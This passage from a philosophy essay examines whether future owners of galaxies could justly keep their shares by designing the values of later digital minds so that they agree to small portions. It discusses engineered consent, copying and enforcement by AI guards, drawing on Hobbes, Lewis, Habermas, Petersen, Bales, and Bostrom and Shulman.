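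Forethought argues that the plan may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. The alternatives it considers would give up far more, for instance by letting one wise AI make all the important decisions in each star system. But this defence works better for a ban on destroying the universe, which keeps every later choice available, than for a rule protecting existing titles, which closes some off. The same machines could just as easily enforce a rule that nobody may claim a galaxy before its release.

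Goldstein and Salib doubt that permanent lock-in is likely, because it would take an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and none has ever existed. They also see no clear reason why groups that can rely on contracts, elections and legislation would want AI to make their bargains so much stronger. Nightwatchmen would be designed to have that kind of dominance in every colony. If people adopted them, only the second doubt would remain, and fear of a rogue colony might give groups a reason to want stronger bargains.

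Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and, ideally, the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Ord expects this isolation in about 150 billion years, when only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will be reachable from here. Stars will still be burning then, and most lives may be lived even later. An owner in the Milky Way could no longer collect rent from a galaxy outside the group, so absentee titles would become worthless. Owners living there might keep theirs, especially if they had built their own guards.

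Until then, later beings would depend on their power to change the rules, but distance would rule out the universal vote that Forethought suggests. Ord calculates that a ship that travels more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region can never send a signal home, even at the speed of light. A region with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so Earth could count votes from at most about 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

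Regional votes would let distant settlers revise their own rules, but a region could then vote to lift the bans that protect its neighbours. A sensible code might let each region change its property laws but not the ban on destroying the universe. Later beings could then decide whether to keep the original property titles, though their vote would be weak evidence of consent if the owners had designed the voters.

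## Creating beings who will agree to their share

If owners can design voters, they can also design the people they bargain with. Suppose Ann is alone in the valley, owns all 100 acres, and has a machine that can create a mind with whatever values she chooses. She could create Cara, who would want half the land, or Delia, who would be content with a tenth of an acre however long she thought about it. Ann creates Delia and offers her a tenth of an acre. Delia gladly accepts and has a long and happy life.

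Delia's agreement is engineered consent, because Ann designed her values so that she would agree. Owners of galaxies who could design later beings' values in this way would no longer need to argue that those beings are unable to bargain, because the owners could bargain with every newcomer and know the result in advance.

The newcomers would not have to be poor either, so any complaint Delia has must be about something other than hardship. On the lowest of Ord's estimates, a thousandth of the cosmic endowment contains 10¹⁸ stars, which is one for each of the 10¹⁸ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Each of the eight billion owners would keep about 125 billion stars.

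### Hobbes, Lewis and Habermas on makers

Hobbes denies that parents have authority over their children because they begot them. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, he bases that authority on the child's consent. An infant cannot say that it consents, so Hobbes presumes it. The mother could have left the infant to die, and he supposes that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy them. If she abandons the infant and a stranger feeds it, the stranger acquires the authority. (This sits awkwardly with Hobbes's view that children have no power to make covenants.)

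Similarly, he says that a victor acquires a right to a defeated soldier's obedience only when the soldier promises to serve in return for his life and bodily liberty. A captive in chains has promised nothing and may justly kill his master.

Hobbes's account gives the owners part of what they lacked, because it obliges some later beings to obey them. Later beings who had promised nothing could take the galaxies back without injustice, but those whom an owner had kept alive would already owe obedience, and Hobbes extends the owner's authority to their children and grandchildren. Newcomers who supported themselves would owe nothing, and presumably neither would a mind locked inside its maker's computer, since it would resemble Hobbes's captive in chains. Hobbes would probably treat Delia's consent as binding, because his test is bodily liberty and only her own desires hold her to the bargain.

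Every generation has some influence over the next, but C. S. Lewis argued in lectures published in 1943 that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleased would rule all of them. Those descendants might inherit wonderful machines, but their makers would already have decided how they would use them. Lewis expected a few hundred people to hold this power over billions. Earlier teachers had also tried to shape children, but they answered to the same moral tradition as their pupils. The new makers would decide what kind of conscience people had, so they could not rely on conscience to make that choice.

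Contractarians need not accept Lewis's belief that all values come from that shared tradition. But they face a similar problem, because they judge whether terms are just by whether the parties agree to them, and Ann has decided what Delia will agree to.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected on related grounds to parents choosing their children's genes. A teenager can argue with her parents and reject what they taught her, but she cannot argue with a genetic programme. Habermas thought that this one-sided and irreversible decision would prevent parent and child from regarding each other as equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can presume that the child would agree. Almost any child would agree to that whatever she came to value, whereas Delia agrees to a tenth of an acre only because of the setting Ann chose.

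### Whom has Ann wronged?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about creating willing servants. Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, defends creating them and imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order from metal or flesh. One button makes a person who enjoys doing laundry as much as we enjoy food. Petersen argues that pressing it cannot wrong that person, because of the non-identity problem, since a different button would have created somebody else.

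The same reasoning seems to clear Ann of wrongdoing. Delia enjoys her life, and she could never have had Cara's 50 acres, because Cara would have been a different person. Cara has no complaint either, since she never existed, and Ann is no worse off.

Petersen accepts that if we can press only one button, it may be wrong to choose the less fulfilling life, even though the choice harms nobody. But he thinks we may add a good life to the world even when a better one is possible. Otherwise, if the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours, we would have to stop having children.

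This argument defends Ann's decision to create Delia better than it defends the share Ann offers her. Once Delia exists, Ann can give her more land without turning her into somebody else. Petersen also thinks makers have duties to the people they have made. If nudity became fashionable and the laundry ran out, we would have to dirty clothes for the laundry-lovers to wash. And if they reasoned their way out of their love of laundry, it would be wrong to make them keep doing it. By the same standard, it would be wrong for Ann to hold Delia to the tenth of an acre if Delia came to want more.

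Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, answers the non-identity argument much as Cormack does, by holding that we can wrong people without leaving them worse off. Suppose a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. Even if she is no worse off, he wrongs her because the choice was hers to make. Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Kavka and Bales both judge that the couple act wrongly, even if the child's life is worth living.

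To explain why, Bales draws on Doran Smolkin's view that we wrong people if we create them without some of the central goods of a flourishing life, such as autonomy. It is hard to argue that 50 acres is such a good for someone who doesn't want the land. Delia's strongest complaint is therefore that Ann interfered with her autonomy by deciding what she would want.

### Non-existence as a disagreement point

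The claim that Delia gains from the bargain assumes that her disagreement point, the outcome if no bargain is reached, is non-existence. But Ann cannot bargain with Delia before Delia exists. Once Delia exists, a failure to agree would leave her alive without land, unless Ann would then switch her off. Gauthier does not let threats of that kind set the starting point for bargaining.

A defender could reply that the contract is imaginary anyway, and that we should picture Delia choosing in advance between this life and none. But some philosophers think we cannot compare existence with non-existence for the person concerned. If they are right, the disagreement point has no value, not even zero, and we cannot say that Delia gains. If we set it at zero, she gains from any life that is even slightly worth living. The child sold into slavery may gain in this sense too, so passing this test does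 little to show that a bargain is just.

Gauthier's proviso raises a similar problem. It compares how a person fares with how she would have fared in the other party's absence. Without Ann, Delia would not have existed, so Ann could keep almost everything without making Delia worse off. We could instead compare Delia's situation with how she would have fared if Ann had disappeared on the day she created Delia. Delia would then have had the whole valley to herself, but Ann chose preferences for her that give her no use for the other 99.9 acres. Judged by those preferences, Delia loses nothing by being fenced out, so this comparison does not protect her either.

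### When one side chooses the other's preferences

Gauthier's bargaining rule also rewards makers for creating beings who want little. Suppose Ann and the being she creates can produce 100 units together but nothing alone. Ann wants as much as possible, so she claims all 100. The new being claims only as much as she could want, just as Ben could claim only the 50 units he was able to store.

| Most the new being wants | New being gets | Ann gets | Relative concession by each |
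|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |
| 50 (Cara) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 (Delia) | Just under 0.1 | Just over 99.9 | About 1/1,000 |

Ann gets 50% more by creating Delia instead of Cara. Yet by Gauthier's measure, both sides concede the least in the bargain with Delia, because each gets almost everything she claimed.

When Ben accepts 40 units from Ann, his agreement is some evidence that the terms suit him, because he has purposes that Ann did not give him. Delia's agreement shows only that the machine worked, since at another setting she would have accepted a millionth of the land, or none. Ann could have had Delia agree to any terms, so Delia's agreement cannot show that these terms are fair.

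Ann's conduct is objectionable because she chose Delia's modest tastes and profits from them, not because there is anything wrong with wanting little. If Delia had acquired those tastes by chance, Ann would simply have been lucky, like someone whose neighbour happens to dislike farming.

A mutual-advantage contractarian will find it hard to make this criticism. Gauthier takes people's preferences as given, and he excludes coercion because its victims will not willingly keep the bargain, a reason that does not apply to Delia, who will willingly keep hers for ever. Gauthier could add a rule against designing the people one bargains with, but makers would need a self-interested reason to accept it. Living workers might demand such a rule to stop undemanding minds from undercutting their wages, but they could insist on it only while the owners still needed them.

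### Manipulation, self-respect and changing one's mind

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski concedes that willing servants might benefit everyone and might even be autonomous on some accounts. He objects to their makers' manipulativeness, which Marcia Baron describes as a vice of being too ready to steer other people. Someone who designs an AI to find one career almost irresistible disregards its capacity to reason about how to live. Chomanski can therefore answer Petersen without identifying a victim. But for the same reason, his argument does not give Delia a claim to any of Ann's 99.9 acres, even if Ann comes to regret her manipulativeness.

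Petersen doubts that designed desires make anyone less free. Natural selection gave us desires we did not choose, and in the distant future it might produce people who love helping others above all else. We would not call those people unfree, so it would be odd to call an exact duplicate of one unfree because a machine made it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that a being's personal history affects how fully its choices are its own. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers design it to plunge happily into the Sun for the sake of science. They compare it with Second Probe, which ends up with almost the same mind and makes the same choice, but more fully as its own, because it first grew up with robot parents, went to school and encountered other ways of life. They conclude that an AI with a human-like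 capacity to reflect on its values should have an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also require such an AI to appreciate its own moral status. In an example from the novelist Douglas Adams, a talking cow recommends its rump to restaurant diners and looks forward to becoming their steak. They blame its makers for giving it so little self-respect that it values its life less than a stranger's meal.

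Delia might pass this test, since someone can own almost nothing, as a monk does, and still regard himself as anyone's equal. She would fail only if she accepted a tenth of an acre because she believed that Ann mattered more.

Delia's freedom to change her values would restrict Ann more. Delia might decide after a thousand years that she wants to plant a forest, and her freedom would be worth much less if permanent owners had taken all the land. Ann would have to keep some land available for Delia to claim later. Owners of galaxies who gave newcomers this freedom could not be sure the newcomers would remain content, so they would have less reason to design contented minds.

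Bales discusses servants whose only desires are to satisfy ours, and thinks both the content and the origin of such desires impair autonomy. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because somebody else wants a clean room. Delia's desires may have nothing to do with Ann's. She might want only to paint, which takes very little land. But Bales also holds that having desires because they serve one's creator's interests impairs autonomy, whatever the desires are. Delia has her modest tastes for this reason, although she would still have far more autonomy than a being who wanted only to serve.

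### Reasons to create undemanding minds

Some makers might have better motives than Ann's. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that we should prefer to create minds whose combined preferences do not conflict strongly with those of existing people or of other new minds. A world full of minds that each wanted every galaxy would be dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI's motives is not wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be.

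They would not put an AI capable of informed consent to work without its consent. But they warn that consent does not reliably protect it, particularly if its maker engineered the consent, or if employers' demand for compliant workers led one unusually compliant mind to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also want any AI that can evaluate its own creation to be likely to approve of it. Because a maker could engineer that approval too, they add that we should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

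Delia is happy, so this last safeguard doesn't help her. Avoiding conflict may justify making her less greedy than Ann, but it hardly explains why Ann should keep 99.9 acres. Ann could have avoided conflict just as well by creating someone who wanted 50 acres and giving her 50.

Bostrom and Shulman also give an example in which present people are the easily satisfied ones, and digital minds gain much more than humans do from the same resources. If these minds received 99.99% of everything and humans received 0.01%, the result might still be at least 90% as desirable, from an ordinary human point of view, as humans keeping everything. So if being easily satisfied is a reason to give Delia less, it may also be a reason to give present people less.

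Elsewhere they suggest minimum shares for people alive today. They see a plausible case for giving everyone at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which is a million stars on Ord's lowest estimate, and a weaker case for letting present humanity control about 10% of all resources. Neither minimum would require anyone to engineer the consent of later beings.

### How upbringing differs

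Parents also shape what their children want, and frugal parents often raise frugal children. If Delia's engineered consent is invalid because somebody else influenced her values, then everyone's consent is invalid for the same reason.

Upbringing is much less reliable than Ann's machine. Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children had always frustrated the plans of educational theorists. Children also hear from people other than their parents, and adults can reflect on their upbringing and reject parts of it. A maker might allow Delia the same freedom, but could then no longer be certain what she would accept. More precise techniques would make some upbringing look more like engineering. A parent who controlled everything a child heard, and tested each lesson on thousands of simulated copies, would have little reason to fear that the child would reject those lessons.

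Motives also matter. Most parents who teach a child to be content with little want to prepare the child for life or pass on values they themselves live by. If a father taught his daughter to despise wealth so that he could keep her inheritance, we would distrust her later agreement to give it up, even if he used only ordinary conversation. We would trust her agreement more if she had spent years away from him and still felt the same way. These are differences of degree, so there will probably be borderline cases. Ann's case is not borderline, because she fixed Delia's values in advance, left no realistic chance that they would change, and did it to keep the land.

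Delia's consent would not bind any of her children who wanted more. To keep the peace forever, Ann would have to control the values of every generation after Delia, or give guards the power to defeat those who disagreed. Hobbes's extension of parental authority to grandchildren would excuse her from seeking their agreement, but by relying on it she would admit that she did not have their agreement.

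### Copies who claim shares

A rule that gave every later being an equal share would remove the benefit of creating undemanding minds, but it would encourage the opposite abuse of creating loyal minds to claim more shares. Suppose Ben returns to the valley, and he and Ann agree to divide the 100 acres equally among everyone living there next spring. Each expects 50 acres. Over the winter Ann makes eight loyal copies of herself. In spring, ten claimants receive ten acres each, and Ann's side holds 90. If Ben also makes eight copies, each side is back to 50 acres, but both have spent resources on copies that gained them nothing.

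The copies would be people with lives of their own, so Ben could not simply dismiss them as a trick. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, how they came into existence should not affect their moral status. But they allow that the law might treat such beings differently for practical reasons. If someone illegally mass-produced copies, for example, the law might limit the copies' political power to reduce the incentive to make them. Bostrom and Shulman share Goldstein and Salib's worry about mass-produced voters, and argue that we must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A universal basic income would need similar limits on reproduction.

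Several rules would stop Ann from gaining land by copying herself.

| Rule | Ann's side, after eight copies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 90 acres | Rewards copying |
| One share for each group of copies | 50 acres | Copies who grow apart must still divide one share |
| Makers provide for new beings out of their own share | 50 acres | Beings with poor makers start with little |
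| No shares for anyone created after the agreement | 50 acres | Excludes all later beings |

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, which would fit the second rule. The *AI 2040* critic would count a person's copies as one, but a commenter pointed out that people might secretly produce many children designed to share their aims. The critic replied that forcing values on children could violate the universal rights in the scenario's epilogue. But a child designed with those values from the start might never feel forced.

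Defenders of the division could use the danger of copying to argue for the last rule. That danger would be a better reason to exclude later beings than their inability to bargain, because it would apply even if everyone's claims counted equally. But the third rule would protect Ben just as well. Adding a minimum endowment to that rule would also limit what Ann could gain by engineering consent. Before creating Delia, Ann might have to put five acres in a trust that Delia and her descendants could draw on at any time and that none of them could sign back to Ann. The law would have to set the minimum without asking Delia, because her answer would depend on how she was designed.

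Officials would need to know what was happening inside private computers to enforce any of these rules. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, copy or alter minds there without anyone outside noticing. They suggest sending in a digital inspector with full access to the machine, which would report any crimes and then discard its memory of everything else.
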